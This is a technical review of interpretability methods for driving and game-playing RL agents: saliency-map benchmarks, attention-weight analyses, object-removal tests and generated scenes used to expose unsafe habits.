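*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* reports a measured version of the weight test for five methods that alter the image. The agents were deep Q-networks for four games, and the comparison covered 1,000 moments from each. Three of the methods passed:

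- occlusion, which covers one square at a time;
- RISE, which covers many random combinations of areas and averages the results;
- SARFA, which looks for changes specific to the chosen action.

LIME, which divides the image into patches of similar colour and fits a simple model to them, passed on two of three similarity measures. It probably failed on the third only because its patch outlines stay the same whatever the network has learned.

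The blur-based method of Greydanus and colleagues had a more serious problem. Its maps changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, although this layer has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. The method adds up the changes in all outputs, so it mostly shows that something in the network has changed. When the researchers measured only the output for the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the output layer.

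### Uncovering and deleting the salient pixels

Passing the weight test shows only that a map depends on the network. The same benchmark used an insertion test to check whether the highlighted pixels matter most. The test starts with a completely covered image and uncovers about 1.2 per cent of the pixels at a time, beginning with the most salient. If the map is right, the output for the agent's chosen action should rise quickly. The score is the area under the curve of this output as pixels are uncovered, and maps of random numbers provide a baseline.

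The researchers ran the test with two coverings, plain black and random pixels. They measured both the Q-value, which includes how good the situation is overall, and the advantage, which concerns the choice between actions. No method did well on all four combinations of covering and output.

| Method | Depends on learned weights | Insertion test |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Yes | Best for the Q-value, if the coverings match |
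| SARFA | Yes | Best for the advantage, if the coverings match |
| RISE | Yes | Most consistent, but rarely the best |
| LIME | On two of three measures | Best in *Breakout* |
| Blurring | Weakly for the output layer | Modestly better than random maps with a black covering |

Which pixels count as most important to an agent at a given moment depends heavily on what the researcher replaces them with. In *Pac-Man*, occlusion maps made with black squares scored 3.08 for the Q-value when the test also used black, while random maps scored 0.53. When the test used random pixels, the same occlusion maps scored 0.54 and random maps scored 0.85. Occlusion maps made with grey squares scored 2.98 on the random-pixel test but did about as badly as random maps on the black test.

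A deletion test instead covers the most salient pixels first and checks whether the output falls quickly. The benchmark excludes this test because perturbation methods also build their maps by covering parts of the image, so the test is too similar to the methods it is meant to evaluate.

In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) used both tests on agents in six environments, including a simple highway simulator. They point out that blurring one patch at a time ignores combinations of patches, so if either of two objects is enough to make an agent brake, the map may miss both.

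Zuo and colleagues' own method, VisionMask, trains a network to draw a separate map for each possible action. The pixels a map keeps should lead the agent to that action, while the rest should favour no action. They report that it was more faithful than five other methods. However, its training closely resembles the tests, so a high score is partly expected. The evidence would be more convincing if the maps also predicted what happens when objects in the scene move.

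### Images the agent never met in training

All these tests have the same problem as the maps themselves. A network learns from its training images, and nothing in training determines how it should respond to a street with a black square in the middle. Atrey and colleagues note that the game could not have produced such images, so the network's response to them may not be well defined.

In the insertion test on *Pac-Man*, for example, covering parts of the screen did more than remove information. The researchers divided each Q-value by the Q-value of the complete image, so every curve ends at 1. The average area under the curve was 3.08, which means that the agent apparently valued many partly covered screens far more highly than the complete one.

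In driving, a blank patch can look like an obstacle. Suppose an agent brakes at −0.60 for a red light and ignores a pedestrian at the kerb (the numbers here are invented). An engineer covers the pedestrian with a black patch, which resembles the back of a dark car, and the agent brakes harder, at −0.90. The squared score used for blur-based maps is then ½ × 0.30² = 0.045, so the pedestrian appears important on the map. If the engineer instead deletes the pedestrian in the simulator, CARLA draws the pavement behind and the braking stays at −0.60, which gives a score of 0.

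The opposite error is also possible. A grey patch can look like empty road, and a blurred pedestrian may still be recognisable enough to keep the agent braking. A re-rendered scene avoids most of these problems because it is an ordinary street image, but it can still be unfamiliar if, for example, the training towns never had an empty pavement at that spot.

### A driving version of the Atrey test

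Suppose saliency maps regularly highlight pedestrians at the kerb. A hypothesis in the form Atrey and colleagues use might be: pedestrians at the kerb are salient, therefore the agent has learned to recognise people about to cross, which makes it brake before the crossing.

An engineer could test this on 200 approaches to crossings in CARLA, with green lights, no other traffic and the altered scene in place from the start of each run.

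| Altered scene | Expected if the hypothesis is right | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian waits at another crossing, at the same distance from the car | Saliency and braking both follow the pedestrian | The agent brakes only at the original crossing |
| The pedestrian wears different clothes | Braking stays about the same | Braking disappears with some clothes |
| The pedestrian walks away from the road | The agent brakes much less | The agent brakes just as hard |
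| A litter bin of the same height stands in the same place | The agent hardly brakes | The agent brakes just as hard |

The first two changes preserve the concept of a person about to cross, and the last two remove it. Moving the pedestrian to the opposite kerb would be a fat-hand intervention, because the person would then have to cross another lane before reaching the car's path, so even a good agent could reasonably brake later.

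The engineer should also decide in advance how large a difference counts. For the litter bin, one measure is the average difference in braking over the $N$ approaches,

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(b_i^{\text{person}} - b_i^{\text{bin}}\right),$$

where $b$ runs from 0 for no braking to 1 for full braking. Say the engineer requires $E$ to be at least 0.3. If the agent brakes at 0.55 on average for people and 0.50 for bins, $E$ is only 0.05 and the hypothesis fails, even if the map highlighted the pedestrian every time. The agent would be braking for upright objects beside the road. That may look safe in the test, but it gives no reason to expect braking for a child who is crouching.

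Among the driving studies, Yang, Wang and colleagues came closest to this procedure. In Duckietown, they removed one lane line at a time and let the original agent drive.

### Maps that predicted what would break an agent

Saliency has also passed some tests of this kind. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* tracks the total saliency on each object through training. "Attention" here means saliency, not the attention weights inside some networks. The researchers mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an output among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, ending at the pixels.

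Researchers trained ten *Breakout* agents with each of four algorithms. At first, all the agents came to rely more on the ball and paddle. Later, agents trained with the two algorithms that learn Q-values, DQN and QR-DQN, shifted back towards the bricks. The bricks ended up with about 60 per cent of the saliency in these agents, compared with about 20 per cent in the A2C and PPO agents. QR-DQN reached about the same game score as A2C and PPO, so comparing scores alone would not have revealed this difference.

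The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the upper wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The saliency totals had correctly indicated which agents would fail and which change would cause the failure. The shift towards the bricks also appeared with three other saliency methods, so it did not depend on one formula.

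In another experiment, agents played versions of *Pong* with two balls. When they could reach only one, they mostly went for the ball with more saliency. They kept this preference when the balls swapped colours. Some agents played a ball even though it had never earned them a reward, and the maps had shown that they were responding to it.

A further experiment used simulated people who had to press the right one of four buttons. With fixed buttons, the agents relied heavily on the sense of their own joint positions, and the researchers suspected that the agents had memorised the movements. New agents trained with buttons that moved had significantly more saliency on the buttons. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with recoloured bricks, because it compares two sets of agents. Moving the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones would have tested the suspicion directly.

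These experiments did better than the Amidar tests partly because the researchers predicted only that an agent would depend on an object, not what it would use the object for, and averaged over many images and agents. The method needs a label for every object, which CARLA can supply. It is harder to apply to distances and speeds, which matter a great deal in driving but are hard to label as objects.

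### Predicting risk from the shape of a map

In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether saliency maps can warn of bad driving plans. They studied BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, three imitation-trained planners that turn images from six cameras into a path for the next few seconds. The data came from 150 scenes in nuScenes, a collection of recorded real driving. The test was open-loop, meaning that the researchers compared each planned path with the recording and no car drove it.

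Their maps mark the image regions that reproduce the planned path when only they are visible, and that change the path when they are missing. From each map they computed three numbers. Entropy measures how widely the saliency spreads over all the pixels:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is pixel $i$'s share of the total. Spatial variance measures how far it spreads within each camera's image. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally it is divided among the $C$ cameras:

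$$G = \frac{\sum_c \sum_{c'} |m_c - m_{c'}|}{2C\sum_c m_c},$$

where $m_c$ is the total for camera $c$. With six cameras, $G$ is 0 if all have equal totals and 0.83 if one camera has everything. Yang and colleagues reasoned that a planner relying on one small area or one camera would be easier to mislead.

They combined the three numbers into two scores, one for path error and one for whether the planned path would hit something. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the one the recorded car took. The table gives the correlation between the first score and path error. For the second score, it gives the probability that a random moment with a collision scores higher than a random moment without one, so guessing would give 0.50.

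| | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path error | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Collisions | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Collisions, in scenes not used for fitting | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Collisions, with maps made by RISE | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Collisions, from number and layout of objects only | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The maps therefore contain a real but modest warning signal, which persists in new scenes. When the researchers flagged the riskiest tenth of moments in those scenes, they caught 40 to 42 per cent of the tenth with the largest path errors. In 1,000 moments, that means finding about 40 of the worst 100. Random flags would find about 10.

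For UniAD, the car's speed alone had a correlation of 0.40 with path error, higher than that of the three saliency-map statistics together. At higher speed, the same misjudgement puts the planned path further from the recorded one. Combining the map statistics with speed and nine other facts about the scene raised the correlation to 0.48, so the maps did add information.

A saliency statistic can predict a failure without explaining it. If heavy rain blurred five of the six cameras and hid the lane markings, saliency would concentrate on the one clear camera and the planned path would be poor. The Gini coefficient would then predict the error, but reliance on one camera would not have caused it, and training the planner to use all six equally might make the path worse. The most informative statistic was entropy for BridgeAD and UniAD but spatial variance for GenAD, whereas a single mechanism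 of over-reliance would more naturally produce the same pattern in all three.

Yang and colleagues report an association between concentrated saliency and errors across many moments, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee about any single moment or as a safety certificate. To show that concentrated saliency causes errors, researchers would have to change how a planner distributes its reliance across its inputs and see whether its errors change. The *Breakout* researchers had at least altered the object their maps picked out.

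The method takes about three to 21 minutes per moment, depending on the planner, so it is too slow to warn a moving car. It could still help an engineer with thousands of recordings decide which to examine first. The engineer would then use altered versions of those scenes to start looking for a cause.

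## What do attention weights say about a driving agent?

Some driving networks already contain attention weights, which can look like an explanation, whereas researchers have to calculate a saliency map separately. Attention weights set how much each input element, such as a car or a stretch of road, contributes to a mixture that the network passes onward. The element with the largest weight may not be the reason for the action, even though the network itself uses the weights.

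### How attention works

Leurent and Mercat (2019), in *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, gave an early RL driving agent an attention mechanism. The agent crosses a junction by choosing to slow down, speed up or keep its speed. Its input is a list of vehicles with their positions, speeds and headings. From the agent's own car the network computes a vector $q$, called the query. From each vehicle $i$ it computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The attention weight of vehicle $i$ depends on how well its key matches the query:

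$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. This formula, called the softmax, makes every weight positive and makes them add up to 1. The output is then an average of the values, in which vehicles with larger weights count for more.

In an example with invented numbers, a car ahead, a cyclist and a parked van have matching scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For simplicity, each value is a single number and the output is a braking signal, which is 0.71 with all three objects present.

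| Object | Weight | Value | Braking signal without the object | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 0.67 | 0.7 | 0.73 | +0.02 |
| Cyclist | 0.24 | 1.0 | 0.62 | −0.09 |
| Parked van | 0.09 | 0.0 | 0.78 | +0.07 |

The car has by far the largest weight, yet removing it changes the braking least. When an object disappears, the softmax shares out its weight among the others, so the output changes by

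$$\alpha_i\,(m_i - v_i),$$

where $m_i$ is the weighted average of the other objects' values. The car's value of 0.7 is close to the 0.73 that the cyclist and van supply without it, so its absence hardly matters. The attention weight is only one of the two factors in this formula.

The weights are even harder to interpret in real networks, which usually have several attention heads, each with its own weights, and often several layers. In a transformer, an early layer can copy information about the cyclist into the vector that represents the van. A later layer that puts a large weight on the van may then be using information about the cyclist.

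Leurent and Mercat drew the weights of their agent's two attention heads as lines between the vehicles. One head gave weight to vehicles from the left, the other to vehicles in front and on the right, and the weights tended to grow as a vehicle came closer. In one scene, the agent had stopped for an approaching vehicle. As soon as that vehicle began to turn right, out of the agent's way, its weight fell and the agent accelerated. This is consistent with the weights showing what the agent responds to, but Leurent and Mercat relied on pictures and did not test this by changing the weights or removing a vehicle. *FLEET* (2026) also relies on pictures without such a test. It describes an RL racing agent with an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness. Some of the agent's attention covers both near and distant parts of the track, which the paper takes as a sign that the agent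 estimates how sharply the track curves.

### The argument over attention in language software

Researchers had tested such readings on text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), Jain and Wallace also removed words one at a time, and the weights did not consistently match the effects of removal. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the weights in trained classifiers and concluded that attention "noisily predicts" how important parts of the input are.

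Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that these results don't show that attention is useless as an explanation, and proposed four tests for determining when it can serve as one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which summarises the exchange, points out that it mostly concerned simple classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Driving networks therefore have to be tested separately. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends using attention weights to form hypotheses and checking them by ablation (disabling part of a network to see what changes).

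In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) tested whether the image areas with high attention weights affect a driving network's output. They trained the network by imitation to predict a human driver's steering from camera images, with an attention weight for each cell of a 10-by-20 grid. They then grouped the heavily weighted areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. In two collections of recorded driving, 62 and 58 per cent of the blobs had no real effect on the output.

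Kim and Canny don't regard this as a malfunction, because in their view attention has to pass on everything that might matter and later layers select what does. For example, their network gave weight to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. The share of blobs counted as spurious may be an overestimate, though. If the left and right lane markings both show where the lane goes, blacking out either one alone may not change the output, so both could be counted as spurious.

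Wan, Li and Kusari (2024), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making*, studied a highway agent trained first to imitate another RL agent and then with PPO. One of its two attention heads responded to the positions of all six neighbouring vehicles, and the other only to the vehicle directly ahead. Before a lane change to the left, the attention weight on the leading vehicle in the left lane rose, and it peaked during the change.

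Wan and colleagues also report that the agent's action is "causally dependent" on the vehicles in the lane it moves into. They inferred this by running a causal discovery algorithm, which looks for patterns of statistical independence, on the attention weights. This method can at best show how the weights relate to one another. They did not remove a vehicle from the target lane to see whether the agent still changed lanes. They also acknowledge that some of the links the algorithm found between other vehicles were spurious.

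### Three agents with different rewards

In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) examined whether the reward used in training changes where an agent's attention goes. They compared three RL agents with the same network design and training data. All three learned with the soft actor-critic algorithm in V-Max, a training framework that Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) introduced in *V-Max*. The framework replays recorded traffic, here from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, while the agent controls one car.

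The input consists of 280 elements called tokens:

- 5 for the agent's own car, one for each of five moments;
- 40 for the eight nearest road users at the same five moments;
- 200 for points on the road layout;
- 25 for five traffic lights at five moments;
- 10 for points along the planned route.

Sixteen learned query vectors collect information from these tokens through attention. Benabdelouahad and colleagues averaged the first attention layer's weights over heads and queries, then added them up for each kind of token.

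The "basic" agent loses one point for a collision, for leaving the road or for running a red light. The "minimal" agent has the same penalties, loses a further 0.2 for being off the route and gains 0.2 whenever it makes progress. The "complete" agent's reward is

$$r^{\text{complete}} = r^{\text{minimal}} + 0.2\, I_{\text{comfort}} - 0.1\, I_{\text{speeding}} - 0.2 \max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{TTC}}{1.5}\right).$$

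Each $I$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. TTC is the time to collision, the number of seconds until the car would hit something if everyone kept their present speed. The last term subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward when a collision is 0.75 seconds away, and nothing when it is more than 1.5 seconds away.

| Share of attention | Basic | Minimal | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route | 7.1% | 33.5% | 16.4% |
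| Road layout | 63.2% | 42.7% | 52.1% |
| Other road users | not reported | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Scenarios | 3 | 50 | 50 |

Benabdelouahad and colleagues conclude that attention to the route depends on the navigation reward. An agent that isn't rewarded for following a route gains little from using the route points. Adding the time-to-collision penalty shifts attention from the route towards other road users and the road.

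The figures for the basic agent are weak support for this, because they come from only three scenarios, two of which ended in a crash. Crashes are unusual for this agent, which avoids collisions, red-light violations and leaving the road in about 97 per cent of scenarios in the full validation set. The choice of scenario also strongly affects the figures. In one scenario that all three agents drove, the basic agent gave 47.6 per cent of its attention to the road layout and the minimal agent 40.2 per cent, a gap of about 7 percentage points compared with 20 in the table.

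The comparison between the minimal and complete agents is better because both drove the same 50 scenarios. However, both rewards contain the same navigation terms, so a difference in navigation reward cannot explain why the complete agent gives the route half as much attention. The route's share is 17 points lower for the complete agent. The road layout accounts for 9.4 of those points and other road users for only 1.4, so the remaining 6 must belong to the agent's own car and the traffic lights.

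The complete reward also adds three terms at once, and any of them could have shifted the attention weights. The comfort bonus, for example, depends on the car's own motion. To isolate the effect of the time-to-collision penalty, researchers would have to train an agent on the minimal reward plus that penalty alone.

A fourth difference may be the penalty for being off the route. Charraut and colleagues, who supplied the basic and minimal agents, give it as 0.6 in their paper. Benabdelouahad and colleagues, who trained the complete agent themselves, give it as 0.2 in theirs. If the minimal agent was trained with the larger penalty and the complete agent with the smaller one, this could explain some of the minimal agent's greater attention to the route.

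Benabdelouahad and colleagues analysed the attention of one trained agent per reward. They argue that the reward must have caused the differences because all three agents started from the same random seed. But once the rewards differ, the agents drive differently and learn from different experiences, so chance can still add to the differences between them. Training several agents with the same reward would show how much attention varies by chance. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* took this approach, using ten agents to compare fixed and moving buttons.

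### Attention and collision risk

Benabdelouahad and colleagues also examined whether attention to other road users rises with danger during a drive. They measured risk as

$$\mathcal{R} = 1 - \frac{\text{TTC}}{3},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1, so risk is zero if a collision is at least three seconds away.

Putting all moments from all drives together can hide such a relationship. Suppose that on a busy street, attention to other road users rises from 8 to 10 per cent as risk goes from 0 to 0.5. On a quiet road with one dangerous car, it rises from 2 to 4 per cent as risk goes from 0.5 to 1. Attention rises with risk in both drives, but in the pooled data the riskiest moments have some of the lowest attention. Benabdelouahad and colleagues therefore calculated a rank correlation $\rho_i$ for each drive and combined the $n$ results with a standard formula that makes correlations suitable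 for averaging:

$$\bar\rho = \tanh\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{artanh}\rho_i\right).$$

For the complete agent, the average correlation within drives was 0.291 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.125 to 0.442), compared with 0.088 when every moment was pooled. The within-drive average leaves out 19 of the 50 scenarios because risk hardly changed in them. Even so, separating the drives is the right approach, and the correlation within them is real but modest.

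Attention weights can correlate with risk even if the agent doesn't act on that risk. Time to collision depends on distance and closing speed, so weights that grow as a car comes nearer would correlate positively with risk, whatever the agent did next. Benabdelouahad and colleagues checked that the number of road users in view did not explain the correlation, but they did not separate risk from distance.

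They also report that attention to other road users rose by 77 per cent from low to high risk. This figure covers only the 16 scenarios in which the correlation was above 0.3. They were almost certain to find a rise in drives chosen because attention rises with risk, so the figure can't be taken as typical.

### The "vigilance" effect

Benabdelouahad and colleagues' boldest claim is that the complete agent keeps giving more attention to other road users even when nothing dangerous is happening. They call this a "vigilance prior" and attribute it to the time-to-collision penalty, from which they say the agent learns that other road users always matter.

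The complete agent had higher calm-phase attention in 16 of the 26 scenarios with enough calm moments to compare. A fair coin gives at least 16 heads in 26 tosses about 16 per cent of the time, so this count alone is weak evidence of a general difference. The reported average gap of 151 per cent covers only those 16 scenarios and omits the ten where the gap was absent or reversed. One scenario with a gap of 564 per cent, where the weights were 0.042 and 0.006, accounts for 35 of the 151 percentage points. Over all 50 scenarios and all levels of risk, the complete agent's attention to other road users was only a third higher, at 5.6 per cent against 4.2.

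The two agents also drive differently, so after a few seconds they are in different situations, as Benabdelouahad and colleagues acknowledge. But each test begins with a second of replayed driving, so both agents start from the same recorded history. Comparing the agents' weights at the first step of all 50 scenarios would remove this problem. The paper reports that the gap is present from the first step, but gives no average for that step across all the scenarios.

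The word "vigilance" also implies safer driving, which the results do not show. Over the full validation set, the two agents avoided failure about equally often, in 97.4 and 97.3 per cent of scenarios. In the attention study's 50 scenarios, eight of the complete agent's drives ended early because it crashed or left the road, while none of the minimal agent's did. Eight failures are too few to prove that the complete agent is worse, but they are a good reason not to treat more attention to other road users as evidence of safety.

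Benabdelouahad and colleagues suggest that engineers use attention to check whether a reward has had its intended effect, though they do not claim that attention explains the agent's decisions. To use it this way, engineers would need to know whether a road user that receives more attention also has more influence on the agent's driving.

### Removing objects one at a time

PlanT is a planner trained by imitation that receives a list of objects. Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) claimed in *PlanT* that the planner's attention weights reliably identify the most relevant vehicle. To test this, they let the rule-based expert that PlanT had imitated react only to the vehicle with PlanT's highest attention. The expert kept 96.8 per cent of its normal driving score, compared with 29.1 per cent when it could react only to the nearest vehicle.

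The attention weights therefore picked out vehicles that mattered to the expert, but those vehicles may still have had little effect on PlanT's own plan. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) tested this in *Attention Is Not Relevance* by removing objects, one at a time, from the input of PlanT 2.0 in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) describes this version of the model and shows that it learned shortcuts from its expert.

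For each object $o$, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez calculated a relevance score:

$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\text{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right).$$

Here $\Delta v_o$ is the change in planned speed when the object disappears, and $\text{ADE}_o$ is the average distance between the planned paths with and without it. If removing a lorry raises the planned speed from 5 to 9 metres per second and moves the path by 0.3 metres, the score is 2, the larger of 2 and 0.2. An object counts as relevant if its score is above 1.

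The two divisors allow for noise. PlanT 2.0's plan can change slightly when the same objects are input in a different order, unlike the output of Leurent and Mercat's attention mechanism. In 99 per cent of cases these changes were below 2.0 metres per second and 1.5 metres. The thresholds are fairly high, so an object that slows the car by 5 km/h counts as irrelevant.

PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight heads each, so there is no single attention weight per object. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tried three ways of combining the weights. Using only the last layer worked worst. Adding up all the weights, as Renz and colleagues had done, found the largest number of relevant objects. Multiplying the layers' weights together, to follow information through the network, gave fewer false alarms but missed more relevant objects.

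They then ranked the objects by attention and looked for the first point where the score dropped by more than a chosen factor $\beta$. Every object above the drop counted as relevant according to attention. Recall is the share of truly relevant objects that this rule selects, and precision is the share of selected objects that are truly relevant. The table gives the results for the summed weights, using the best $\beta$ for each measure.

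| Scene | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, straight | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Single lane, junction | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes, junction | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

On a straight single-lane road, attention nearly always identifies the one vehicle that matters, usually the vehicle ahead. But its precision is low. When the rule selected one object on such a road, removing it made a real difference in only about 28 per cent of cases. The vehicle ahead tends to receive high attention even when, for example, it is moving fast enough not to hold the car up. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT 2.0 may have learned this from its expert, which adjusts its speed to the vehicle directly ahead.

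In one junction example, the vehicle ahead has the highest attention although it is already leaving the junction, while the rule misses a vehicle crossing the car's path. Someone relying on attention would think the car was responding to the harmless vehicle.

The recall of about 48 per cent with two relevant objects needs more caution, because the selection rule may have caused much of the drop. Suppose four objects have attention scores of 10, 8, 2 and 1.5, and the first two are the relevant ones. With the $\beta$ of 1.1 used for these recall figures, the rule stops after the first object, because the ratio of 10 to 8 is 1.25, which exceeds $\beta$. Recall is then 50 per cent, even though the two relevant objects have the highest scores. With a $\beta$ of 2, the rule would have selected both. Counting how often the two relevant objects have the two highest scores would show how much of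 the problem lies in the attention weights.

### When removal gives the wrong answer

The removal test can also miss relevant objects. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a car waiting to turn left while two vehicles approach. Either vehicle alone would make the car wait, so removing only one does not change its decision, and the test labels both as irrelevant.

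Lusvarghi and colleagues avoided this by starting from an empty road and adding one object at a time, which correctly shows that each vehicle alone would stop the car. The PlanT study used removal, so if attention selected one of the two vehicles in the waiting-car example, the selection would have counted as a false alarm. The study's precision figures may therefore be somewhat too low. The removal test does work in another of its examples, where two slow vehicles block both lanes of a road, because taking away either vehicle opens a lane. Removing objects in pairs as well as singly would cover both cases.

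Results can also vary when nothing in the scene has changed. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) erased objects from camera images and measured how this changed the paths planned by Alpamayo 1, an already trained vision-language driving model. The model samples its paths at random, and only about 40 per cent of the three most influential objects in a scene stayed in the top three across three random seeds. Comparing attention with a single run of object removals on such a model would partly measure chance.

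### What is still untested for RL agents

The reward study and the PlanT study can both be right because they changed different things. Benabdelouahad and colleagues compared the attention weights of agents trained with different rewards, while Lusvarghi and Gozalvez changed the scene given to one trained network and looked at its plan. A reward could shift attention towards other road users in a predictable way, even if the road users with the most attention are not the ones that explain why the car braked.

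Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's result may not hold for RL agents. PlanT 2.0 may favour the vehicle ahead because its expert did, and an agent trained by reward has no expert to copy. The V-Max agents also use a different network, in which information about a road user reaches the policy only through attention from the 16 query vectors to the input tokens. In PlanT 2.0, information can pass between objects over eight layers. Attention might therefore be a better guide to what influences the policy in the V-Max agents, but a small weight can still multiply a large value, as in the example with the cyclist.

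None of these studies compares an RL driving agent's attention weights with the effect of removing objects from the scene. Zuo and colleagues removed cars from scenes in the racing game *Enduro* and saw an RL agent's action change, but they were checking maps from their own method, VisionMask, not attention weights.

The V-Max agents would suit such a test well, since an engineer can delete a road user from the input list and compare the agent's steering and acceleration with and without it. To settle the question about rewards too, researchers could train five agents with the minimal reward alone and five more with each of the three extra terms added separately, for a total of 20. Charraut and colleagues report that one training run takes 12 to 48 hours on a single graphics card, so all 20 would take at most 40 days on one card.

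All the agents should then receive the same recorded moments, with each nearby road user removed in turn. If the time-to-collision penalty makes agents respond more to other road users, removing those road users should change the actions of agents trained with the penalty more than the actions of the minimal agents. If the agents differ only in their attention weights, "vigilance" describes only those weights.

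## Can these methods expose dangerous driving habits?

Saliency maps and attention weights explain an agent's response to a scene somebody has already picked. Chen and colleagues' masks helped explain two collisions, but only after they had happened. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) instead chose a reaction, such as braking or a very low expected reward, and had a program generate scenes that produce it. An engineer can then look through the scenes for anything odd or missing.

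### From a generated scene to a test

The generator consists of two networks. An encoder $f$ compresses a scene $s$ into a distribution over 100 numbers, and a decoder $g$ turns such numbers back into a scene. Rupprecht and colleagues trained both on 10,000 images from the agent's own experience, minimising

$$L(s) = L_p(s) + \eta L_a(s) + \lambda D_{KL}\big(f(s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

$L_p$ measures how much the rebuilt scene differs from the original, with more weight on pixels that are highly salient to the agent. Without this weighting, the generator tends to lose small objects such as the ball in *Pong*. $L_a$ is the difference between the agent's outputs for the two scenes, so the agent has to respond to the rebuilt scene as it did to the original. The last term keeps the compressed numbers close to a standard bell curve $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, so that a search for new scenes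 can start from random numbers.

The search then adjusts the compressed numbers $x$ to minimise

$$E(x) = T\big(\pi(g(x))\big) + \alpha R(x),$$

where $R$ keeps $x$ near the bell curve and $T$ is the target, which the engineer chooses. For an agent with Q-values $q_1, \dots, q_m$, one target is

$$T^-(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}.$$

With a large $\beta$, this is almost equal to the highest Q-value, so minimising it leads to scenes in which even the best action has a low Q-value. Other targets lead to scenes in which every action is good, one action is good and another is terrible, or a single action such as braking has a very high value.

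Rupprecht and colleagues built a driving simulator and trained RL agents in it with A2C. One agent learned to drive fast without swerving and to avoid pedestrians. Most of the scenes they generated for its brake action contained cars and people, but one showed an empty road. They took this as a sign that the agent brakes unnecessarily, though they report no drive that confirms it.

Rupprecht and colleagues did run such a test on another agent. Its input was four successive images in which every pixel is labelled with a category such as road, car or person. It had trained among "reasonable pedestrians", who crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. The researchers generated scenes with a low expected return. The 16 they show contain traffic lights, intersections and other cars, but in none is the agent's car about to hit a person. They suspected that the agent had not learned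 how serious it is to hit somebody. To check, they put it in a simulator with "distracted pedestrians", who look at their phones and cross without watching for cars, and the agent ran people over.

The test was essential because the pedestrians could have been missing for another reason. If the generator was trained on drives in the same simulator, it had received hardly any images of a person stepping in front of the car and may have been unable to draw one, whatever value the agent would have given it. Rupprecht and colleagues show that 73 per cent of generated scenes differ from the nearest training image in more than a fifth of their pixels, but different buildings and parked cars could account for that without any new kind of event. The expected return also comes from A2C's critic, while the policy controls the braking.

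The test doesn't show how bad the habit is. Rupprecht and colleagues don't report how many people the agent hit, and even a careful agent may hit someone who steps out two metres ahead of the car. A second agent trained among distracted pedestrians would provide a baseline. The agent probably developed the habit because it could ignore pedestrians during training with almost no penalty.

The same steps worked on an agent playing the submarine game *Seaquest*, where the player has to surface for air. Scenes generated to favour "up" often showed low oxygen, as expected, but so did scenes generated for every other action. The researchers suspected that the agent did not connect low oxygen with surfacing, and when they let it play, it died mainly of suffocation.

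### Good driving for the wrong reason

A policy can also do well in training by relying on a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that copies a human driver from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so it predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. If the engineer covers the dashboard, the network has to rely on seeing the pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

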